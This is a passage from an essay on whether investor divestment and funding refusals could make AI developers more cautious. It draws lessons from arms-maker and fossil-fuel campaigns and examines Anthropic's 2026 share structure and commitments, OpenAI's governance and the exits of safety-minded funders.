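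To show that exclusion lists led arms makers to stop producing the weapons, researchers would need to follow makers in countries outside the treaty and check whether those on the lists stopped sooner than those that investors had overlooked. They would also have to account for lost orders, which could have led makers to stop anyway. Nobody appears to have done this, and there may be too few makers for a clear answer. Hanwha would be hard to classify because it gave up the business but the weapons stayed in production.

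### Investors return to arms makers

Disapproval of ordinary weapons faded quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The fund company of the Swedish bank SEB had tightened its rules against arms makers the year before, but within weeks of the invasion it decided to let some of its funds invest in them again. The fund managers of UBS and Allianz relaxed their restrictions in 2025. By then, many European politicians who had welcomed such exclusions wanted pension money to pay for rearmament.

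Some of these funds may have changed their minds about defence, and others may have regretted missing the profits. The German arms maker Rheinmetall's share price rose more than tenfold between early 2022 and mid-2025. If fear of Russia was the main reason the funds returned, those in countries near Russia should have returned sooner than those further away that were missing the same profits. Nobody seems to have made that comparison either.

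A fund that sold Rheinmetall in 2021 and bought it back in 2025 paid far more for the same shares and could not vote as a shareholder in the meantime. Funds have generally kept their bans on cluster munitions, which suggests that stigma lasts longer when a treaty supports it. But that support can weaken. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty in March 2025.

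Technology companies have changed course too. Kemp and colleagues point to Google's decision in 2018 not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images, as a sign that AI companies respond to public pressure. The pressure came mainly from Google's own employees. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### Fossil fuels

The environmentalist Bill McKibben and his group 350.org began their fossil fuel divestment campaign in 2012, with an article that called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used text-analysis software to trace the campaign's influence through 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They summarised the results in an article for The Conversation, *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*.

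Schifeling and Hoffman looked for a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes milder ones seem reasonable. The standard example is Malcolm X, whose arrival in the debate over civil rights made Martin Luther King Jr. look moderate to white Americans. The researchers found that divestment spread quickly as a news topic and that ideas such as a carbon tax gained ground along with it. The business press took up the idea of "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that lose their value because nobody will be allowed to burn them. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England were soon making a version of the activists' argument. Naomi Klein's more radical call to "shred capitalism" barely influenced the wider debate.

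It is less clear that the campaign caused the shift. Kemp and colleagues note that McKibben's article drew on a report about unburnable carbon by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, so the financial argument already existed and might have spread without a divestment campaign. Governments were also preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference, which may have contributed to the shift. In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman said that few journalists had previously written about stranded assets or cap-and-trade, a system in which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute. That can't be right about cap-and-trade, which was widely covered in 2009 when the House of Representatives passed a bill to create it. A stronger test would compare newspapers in places with active campaigns to similar newspapers elsewhere.

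News coverage is also only a step towards a law. The United States still has no federal carbon tax, and a study suggests that news of divestment does little to build public support for one. *Fossil fuel divestment and public climate change policy preferences* (Schwartz, Lendway and Nuri, 2023) reports four survey experiments with about 3,900 people in the United States, India and South Africa. In three of them, people read a mock news story about 1,000 organisations that were considering whether to divest. Some people, chosen at random, read that the organisations had divested, and the others read that they had decided against it. The story also varied the cost of divesting and whether the group included unlikely members, such as businesses and religious organisations. In the fourth experiment, some Americans watched a video made by 350.org.

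Afterwards, all participants answered questions about climate policies, including taxes, regulations and government spending. News of divestment made no meaningful difference to their support for these policies, even when divesting was expensive or the group was diverse. It also didn't consistently make people think worse of fossil fuel companies.

This is the only one of these histories in which researchers have made the comparison needed to test the argument, and the result went against the campaigners. But they tested only one way a campaign could work. Most people already have firm views on climate change, and a single article or video may not be enough to change them. A campaign could still work by recruiting activists or by worrying a few powerful people. Media pressure seems to have worked on some of the banks that financed mountaintop mining, and one banker tired of protests can matter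 more to a coal company than thousands of newspaper readers. No one seems to have checked whether the banks that divestment campaigners targeted adopted stricter coal policies than other banks.

### The argument applied to extreme risks

Kemp and colleagues extend the case for investor campaigns to companies whose products could cause a global catastrophe, and include advanced AI among the possible targets. They argue it is wrong to fund or profit from something that endangers a large part of humanity. Universities and churches have a special reason to avoid doing so because they intend to last forever. Large pension funds invest across the whole economy, so they lose if one company's risk-taking ruins the others.

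The moral argument supports selling even to a less cautious buyer, because it concerns what investors profit from, not who controls the company. The argument about pension funds doesn't support such a sale, because a fund that sells its AI shares remains just as exposed to a catastrophe. Kemp and his colleagues accept that nobody can escape a catastrophe by picking different stocks. Such a fund should do whatever lowers the risk most, which may mean keeping its shares and voting them.

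They thought campaigns work best when there is an obvious villain, a better alternative to invest in, a well-funded organisation behind them, and investors with real leverage. Climate change meets all four conditions. For advanced AI, they rated the villain and the alternative as "mixed" and investors' leverage as "medium", and they knew of no campaign. DeepMind and OpenAI were building potentially dangerous systems while also leading research on safety, so the same company could be both villain and hero. Their examples are mostly from 2020 or earlier, and they expected the difference between responsible and irresponsible developers to become clearer.

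For now, Kemp and his colleagues recommend starting with talks. Investors would ask companies to disclose contracts in worrying areas, agree on customers they will not serve, and discuss the dangers at board meetings. Companies that refused or broke the agreement would face shareholder protests and eventually divestment. But Kemp and his colleagues say talks are close to hopeless when the dangerous activity is central to the business, as it is for the big oil companies. The same would be true of a company that only develops AI, if more capable models are themselves the danger.

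Stigma also depends on the public rejecting the industry's defence. Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, and their denials became harder to believe as the evidence grew. An AI developer can admit the danger and say that if it stops building the technology, someone more reckless will build it instead. To stigmatise such a company, campaigners would have to rebut that argument, which is very similar to the argument that selling its shares hands control to less cautious owners.

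## Who controls the leading AI companies and where their money comes from

Selling shares can hand control to a less cautious owner only if those shares carry enough votes to affect decisions. At most of the leading AI developers they don't, because founders, a foundation or a trust hold the decisive votes. Refusing to supply new money might have more effect. Anthropic has committed to paying $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and will have to get that money from customers, investors or lenders.

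### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
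| F (one share) | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors, but has no general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

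The general vote decides almost all shareholder matters. It also elects three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they win whenever they agree. Any four of the seven founders can decide how the whole 50.1% is cast, because their company votes as a majority of its members choose (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders generally can't change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

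The founders can keep this power while giving away most of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). These donations could make them somewhat more willing to pay for caution. Broccardo and colleagues argued that the largest owners resist costly safeguards because they lose the most from them. A safeguard that lowered Anthropic's value by 1% would cost each founder $200 million today, but $40 million after the donations.

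The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The four current members are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. There is one vacancy. Members serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors, so no shareholder can vote them out directly. But the trust's hold on the board is less secure than its four seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

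Ordinary investors did have one important vote, on the founders' control. Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who had sold earlier missed that vote, and those who bought in November had to accept the arrangement.

### When public votes could count

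A disagreement among the founders could give the public the deciding votes. If no majority of founders agrees, the founder share follows the Class A vote, so a proposal with 55% support among Class A votes passes. This should be rare, because seven founders who all vote yes or no can't tie. A deadlock would require an abstention, a choice between more than two options, or a founder's departure that left three on each side. The founders would also still hold about 14% of the Class A shares, though they presumably wouldn't all vote the same way.

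Departures could also end the founders' control. The founder share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for 90 days. Public shareholders could then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point.

Amazon, Google and other partners hold Class N shares, which have no vote but generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. After the offering and a private sale alongside it, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into a charitable fund. About a third of all Anthropic's shares have no vote.

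If Amazon sold its whole stake to outside buyers, they would get about 18% of the Class A votes, or 9% of the general vote, diluting the votes of existing Class A holders. The buyers still could not outvote the founders. But such a sale gives more reason to worry about less cautious owners than an ordinary one does, because the buyers gain votes that the seller never had.

Shareholders also have a power that doesn't depend on winning a vote. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to weigh the two. At $83 a share, that takes about 24,000 shares. Courts give directors a lot of discretion, so such a case would be hard to win, but investors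 who sell all their shares can no longer bring one.

### What selling 1% of Anthropic would do

Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic. That figure is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. One percent of the company is therefore about 181 million shares, worth $15 billion.

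Suppose a worried investor sells that many Class A shares to someone who doesn't care about AI safety at all.

- **Votes moved:** 181 million. That is about 1.5% of the Class A votes, since a third of all shares have none, and about 0.75% of the general vote.
- **Power moved:** none while the founders agree. They have 50.1% before and after the sale, and the trust elects the same four directors.
- **Money withdrawn from Anthropic:** none. The $15 billion passes from the buyer to the seller.

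The sale might still lower the share price. If the price fell by 1%, as the estimates for single companies suggest, Anthropic would raise $500 million less from a later share issue that would otherwise have raised $50 billion. Under Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, the loss would be far smaller.

A sale fifty times as large would have the same effect on control. Someone who owned every Class A share still could not elect a director against the wishes of the founders and the trustees. The takeover that Broccardo and colleagues feared, in which a selfish bidder buys out everyone and cancels the safeguards, could not happen at Anthropic without the founders' consent. The founders could become less cautious themselves, but outside shareholders could not prevent that by keeping their shares.

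### How the other companies compare

Founder control is common among technology companies. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has over half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. It also mentions Elon Musk's shares with extra votes in SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026.

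| Company | Who can outvote whom | Votes moved by selling 1% of all shares | What the sale could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four of seven founders outvote everyone else in general votes; the trust elects most of the board | About 0.75% | Nothing while the founders agree |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, whatever Microsoft and other investors want | None in choosing the board | Nothing on the board |
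| SpaceX | Musk outvotes everyone else | Less than 1% | Nothing |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together outvote everyone else, but neither can alone | About 0.8%, or none if the shares are the non-voting kind | Nothing unless the two founders disagree |
| Meta | Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else | About 0.5% | Nothing |
| Microsoft | Nobody has a majority; each share has one vote | 1% | A close vote |
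| Amazon | Nobody has a majority; Jeff Bezos owns less than a tenth | 1% | A close vote |
| Nvidia | Nobody has a majority; each share has one vote | 1% | A close vote |

OpenAI's arrangement dates from its reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation then owned about 26% of the company. Microsoft was the largest shareholder, with about 27%, but had no power to choose the board. Later investment has reduced both stakes.

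However, the people with formal control of a company can't always exercise it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and to OpenAI's staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Microsoft's influence came from its money, its computers and its ability to hire people. Another investor would not have gained any of these by buying a few OpenAI shares.

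The companies where ordinary shareholders' votes could count are Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. All three supply frontier AI developers, and Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models. Asking these companies to vote for caution at Anthropic would be pointless, because their shares in Anthropic carry no general vote. Shareholders could more usefully ask what the companies require of developers that rent their computers or buy their chips.

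### How much of the offering reached Anthropic

Anthropic's share offering was worth $81 billion when the company set the price, as newspapers reported, and nearly all of that was for shares sold by Anthropic itself (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares from the company. This raised the total to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

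Not all of that was extra money. Google paid $10 billion for its new shares, but this halved the $20 billion of financing it had already offered Anthropic. The chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion, which counted towards its earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installed AMD's chips. Zinner explains that these two purchases gave Anthropic $12.5 billion sooner and with no further conditions, replacing money it might have drawn later. The offering and the private sale therefore added about $105 billion to what investors had already promised.

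A small boycott of Anthropic's public offering would have achieved very little. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes, and demand was strong enough for it to sell more shares at a higher price. If enough investors had refused to buy that the price fell to $70, Anthropic would still have raised $77 billion, about $14 billion less than it did.

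The first trade was at $111.50, which suggests that many people wanted shares but had not received them. If so, a modest boycott would mostly have let those people buy at $83 and reduced the first-day jump. But that price lasted only briefly. The shares fell almost to $83 the next day and closed at $88.91, so a boycott by several large funds might have cost the company some money.

### Chipmakers as investors

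The seven companies in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, which leaves about $12.5 billion for Nvidia, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC together. OpenAI has similar backers. In February 2026 it announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, some of which is conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia.

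Suppliers have a reason to invest that a pension fund lacks, because the developer may spend the money on their products. Suppose a chipmaker spends 30 cents to produce each dollar's worth of chips it sells. If it buys $1 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost $300 million to make for $1 billion of shares. This is a bargain only if the developer wouldn't have bought the chips anyway and the shares keep their value. A supplier can therefore profit at a share price that other investors would refuse to pay, which makes suppliers obvious candidates to replace investors who stay away.

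Suppliers may also get influence that their non-voting shares don't give them. Zinner describes contracts that let suppliers decide when Anthropic can draw on their financing, which deliveries release a payment, and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. He adds that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. But if cautious lenders refused to deal with a developer and its suppliers lent the money instead, some power would pass to companies that earn more when the developer uses more chips. That shift would be closer to what critics of divestment fear than any effect of selling Class A shares.

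Anthropic's main suppliers are also its rivals. Anthropic warned in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Google might press a developer to be more careful because it wants to slow a competitor down, or less careful because it wants to sell the developer more computing capacity.

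### State funds

Governments have also become major backers of AI developers. MGX, an investment company set up by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. An arm of Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Outside the Gulf, Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. Developers usually announce the size of a funding round but not what each investor paid, so it is hard to say exactly how much the Gulf states own.

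Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed taking Gulf money in a message to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian governments, but thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without the money, and wanted to accept it as a purely financial investment. This is some evidence that a refusal by very large investors could have slowed Anthropic down then. It is weaker evidence that a refusal could do so today, because the company has since raised about $117 billion in one week, mostly from public investors.

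Under the companies' share structures, neither a Gulf fund nor a cautious pension fund can outvote Anthropic's founders, OpenAI's foundation or Musk. A government might have more influence by hosting data centres than by owning shares. OpenAI and its partners are building a large group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, where the state controls the land, the electricity and the permits. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has asked a developer to weaken a safeguard.

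### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Most of the new money will pay for computers. In the weeks before the listing, news outlets' figures for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $276 billion to $901 billion, largely because the outlets counted different things.

Anthropic's October filing left the total for its computing commitments blank (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), so readers made their own estimates. Forlini added $417 billion of signed deals to an estimate of what Anthropic would spend on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave a total in an amended filing at the start of November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and raised it slightly on 10 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks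 in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) identifies the part that Anthropic owes to three companies even if it never uses the capacity.

| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases agreed by 30 June 2026 | Global Data Center Hub |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | Sean |
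| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not yet started | Global Data Center Hub |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals plus $125–150 billion for Google's chips | Forlini |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases together, in the filing from the start of November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the filing of 10 November | EconoTimes |

These amounts can't be added together, because they overlap. For instance, a contract to rent chips from Google may appear both in the amount owed to Google and in the amount for leases. New and amended deals after June added about $245 billion to the total. Adding that to the June purchases and leases gives $832 billion, which is near Mowshowitz's estimate and not far below the official total, despite the overlap.

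Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments on that date and $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started. The $417 billion probably comes from a note to the 2025 accounts about deals that Anthropic signed after the year ended.

The $900.9 billion is the best single figure, but Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. Of the slightly earlier total, $213.8 billion depended on conditions or came with a right to cancel, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The payments are also spread over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

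### Who pays for the buildings

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of what it uses. A data-centre developer signs Anthropic as a tenant, then uses the lease to borrow the money to build. Some of the contracts for power and buildings run for 20 years, while leases for Broadcom's equipment last five, so the lenders are relying on Anthropic to keep paying long after the first chips are obsolete.

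Suppliers have also offered Anthropic financing, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom and $15 billion from Amazon, on top of what remains of Google's offer. Anthropic has also started to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that other companies run for it. Rent will total $125.2 billion over five-year leases.

Larger companies borrow in their own names. Alphabet raised about $32 billion in a few days in February 2026, partly by selling a 100-year bond. Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, sold $25 billion of bonds in the same month. Bonds don't come with votes, so investors who refuse to buy them don't give up any control.

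### Where refusing new money could matter

Refusing to fund a company that can fund itself achieves little. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia earn large profits from selling chips or from other lines of business. If lenders turned them down, they could build fewer data centres at a time or pay smaller dividends.

Anthropic relies more on outside investors, but it does not currently need new money from them. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before its offering, which then raised about $117 billion. Its commitments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, so it could meet them for more than two years without any customer revenue, assuming it had no other costs. Customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would pay as much as the offering raised in less than two years.

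Customers may therefore be a better target than investors. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic must keep paying for its computers. Unlike an investor who sells shares, a business that cancels its subscription takes money away from the company. But the business will probably switch to another AI developer, which may be less careful.

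Refusing to lend for data centres is more promising than refusing to hold shares, since lenders are harder to replace, as coal companies found. But the banks behind most of the coal companies' debt had stopped lending to them. AI projects borrow from banks, insurers, private funds, bond buyers, state funds and their own suppliers, and most of these lenders would have to agree to refuse.

A single backer can be easy to replace in good times. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan, which Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle replied that the project's developer had chosen another partner and that work was on schedule. Blue Owl's reasons were financial, but if it had refused on ethical grounds, the result would presumably have been the same.

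A refusal to invest would have more effect in a slump. Suppliers can invest so much in AI companies because those companies buy so much from them, so if AI spending fell, suppliers would have less money to offer just when developers needed it most. State funds might still invest, and they would be in a much better position to demand contract terms such as board seats or access to models. A cautious investor with cash could also set terms, such as lending only if the developer agreed to stronger security or outside tests.

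Having less money could also make a developer less careful. Anthropic's payments over the coming year average $5.9 billion a month, and some of them fall due whether or not it uses the capacity it is paying for. If it delayed a model by a month to fix a safety problem, it would lose sales and still have to pay most of those bills. A developer with $200 billion in the bank can afford to wait, while one that has to persuade lenders every few months may feel it can't. But a developer with $200 billion can also build larger models sooner.

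## What happened when safety-minded funders of AI companies left, sold or stayed

AI developers depended on a handful of donors and investors before they could raise $100 billion in a week. Several of these funders feared the technology they were paying for. Some later left, and others kept their stakes. Their cases show what power the funders' money gave them, who had that power afterwards, and whether the developer became less careful.

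### Elon Musk leaves OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Musk gave it about $38 million over the next few years. A nonprofit has no shares, so his power came from his seat on the board and from being one of the largest donors.

Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, explain much of why he left. In 2017 the founders realised they needed far more money than donors would give, and discussed setting up a company that could take investment. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own most of its shares and initially control its board. Co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Musk held back his donations during the dispute, then proposed attaching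 OpenAI to his carmaker, Tesla. The others declined, and he left the board in February 2018.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023. It got no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could use the models in its own products. Its motive was commercial. A month before the first investment, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI.

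It is unclear whether control of OpenAI passed to a less cautious owner when Musk left. He had warned that AI could destroy humanity, and the company that came in after him was racing Google, but there is little sign that he would have used his power to make OpenAI more cautious. In the emails he mostly complains that OpenAI is falling behind Google, and he proposes raising more money and giving himself more control. In 2023 he founded a rival developer, xAI. It published no safety report when it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, although an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler that same week.

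OpenAI would probably have needed an investor like Microsoft even if Musk had stayed. In December 2018 he wrote that it needed billions of dollars a year, far more than he had ever given it. He was rich enough to match Microsoft's first billion, and at the start he had offered to cover any part of a $1 billion pledge that other donors didn't. But funding everything after that would have meant selling a lot of Tesla shares.

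Musk's departure had an effect that selling shares usually doesn't. He later founded xAI, which added a competitor to a race he said he feared.

### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Most of the grantmaker's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million OpenAI says it received in total donations. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than anything the money would pay for, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

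This was more power than most shareholders get, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive and no investor could remove them. Yet while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, accepted Microsoft's first $1 billion investment and began selling access to its models. It also adopted some unusual safeguards, capping early investors' returns at 100 times their money and promising to stop competing with any careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. It isn't publicly known whether Karnofsky's presence affected any of these decisions.

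Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, and several colleagues had left the company to found Anthropic. Later that year Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director. Open Philanthropy had no right to choose a successor, but the board still appointed someone who took the dangers of AI seriously.

Toner was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff brought him back by threatening to leave, and they also had a financial reason to want him. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

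Control of OpenAI passed from cautious directors to people whom the staff and Microsoft found more acceptable. This happened because the directors used their power and lost, not because a cautious funder sold. It is less clear whether OpenAI became less careful as a result. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing a decline over several years, so it had probably started before the board's defeat.

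### What Jaan Tallinn got for his money

By 2023, Jaan Tallinn had concluded that his plan to displace indifferent investors at Anthropic had failed. He has since given a fuller account of what his 2021 investment did and didn't achieve.

Tallinn is confident that Anthropic didn't need his money. He thinks its founders would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better price. As he understands it, they preferred investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. Having such investors may also have helped them recruit their first staff, but he isn't sure.

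If he is right, his investment did little to speed up AI, because someone else would have provided the money. But that would also have limited what he could demand, since a company with many willing investors can turn down one who sets conditions. The founders may already have wanted what he wanted, in which case he supported their caution but didn't add to it.

The investment did come with a potentially important vote. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave shareholders two ways to change the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. One required separate majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A shares sold in Tallinn's round, and the other voting preferred shares, so the Series A investors could block a change made that way. The other, which they could not block alone, required a very large majority of the voting shares. That threshold had reached 85% by late 2025.

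Those votes transferred with the shares, so if Tallinn and the other early investors had sold to people who disliked the trust, the buyers could have helped to weaken it. Selling could more plausibly have removed a safeguard here than in any of the other cases. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the share classes that Anthropic adopted for its listing no longer include Series A.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

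The crypto exchange FTX and its sister company Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic under an agreement first signed in October 2021. Their founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also gave money to AI safety research. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the managers who took over had to sell the stake to repay FTX's customers.

The sellers' reasons had nothing to do with Anthropic's conduct, so the sale is a natural test of what happens when a safety-minded investor leaves. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), filed in the bankruptcy court, names the 24 buyers of the first two thirds of the stake, who all paid $30.0045 a share.

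| Buyer | Shares | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million |
| Forge Investments (two funds) | 1,026,013 | $30.8 million |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million |
| Golden Arc and Iron Pine | 833,208 | $25.0 million |
| Craig Falls, an individual | 666,667 | $20.0 million |
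| Manhattan West | 609,908 | $18.3 million |
| Constitutional AI Governance Fund 2 | 599,910 | $18.0 million |
| Goanna Capital | 500,000 | $15.0 million |
| Hiive (two funds) | 483,226 | $14.5 million |
| Augment Collective | 335,000 | $10.1 million |
| Alpha Square, Arceau Capital and QW Ventures | 333,283 each | $10.0 million each |
| Telesoft, Type One Ventures, Millennia Capital and Picton Mahoney | About 166,000 each | $5.0 million each |
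| Ford Foundation | 166,641 | $5.0 million |
| Omidyar Network | 49,992 | $1.5 million |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | 33,328 | $1.0 million |

The sale totaled $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, though that article gave Fidelity's part as $50 million. Mubadala bought 57% of the shares on offer. The list of buyers doesn't fully show who ended up with the rest, because firms like Forge and Hiive buy shares in private companies on behalf of other investors. Bitcoinist reported that FTX sold its remaining 15 million shares about two months later for another $452 million, and that the venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer.

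An authoritarian government bought much of a stake in Anthropic that had belonged to a donor to AI safety. But FTX's shares carried no votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*, so the sale did not change who controlled the company. Anthropic received none of the money.

Anthropic could also influence who bought the shares. CryptoSlate reported that Anthropic's founders had told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia, on national security grounds. While the company was still private, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its shares without its board's approval was void. A worried investor in a private developer can therefore ask the company to help find a suitable buyer. But the founders allowed Abu Dhabi to buy shares, so their approval did not guarantee a cautious owner.

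### Three foundations that bought in

The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought FTX's shares in Anthropic, hoping to make the company's owners more responsible. Mike Kubzansky, who ran Omidyar Network, had offered to join an earlier funding round as an investor who cared about the company's mission, but was too late. According to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, he then called nearly a dozen other foundation heads about the FTX shares. A couple of foundations pulled out because they doubted such a rich company needed their money.

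The three that went ahead spent $7.5 million, less than 1% of the sale. They had no votes and no side agreement with Anthropic, but they hoped for regular conversations. They mainly asked that companies adopting AI give their workers a say in how to use it. "We're under no illusions," Kubzansky said about how much influence they would have.

Omidyar Network (2024) hoped that even a few mission-minded shareholders would help protect Anthropic's priorities. It also praised the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a buffer against investors' influence, but the trust also limits the influence of well-meaning investors. There is no public evidence that the foundations changed any of Anthropic's decisions. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon remove limits on autonomous targeting, the kind of caution these investors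 wanted. Anthropic's managers made that decision, and nothing suggests they needed encouragement from holders of non-voting shares.

### Norway keeps its technology shares and votes them

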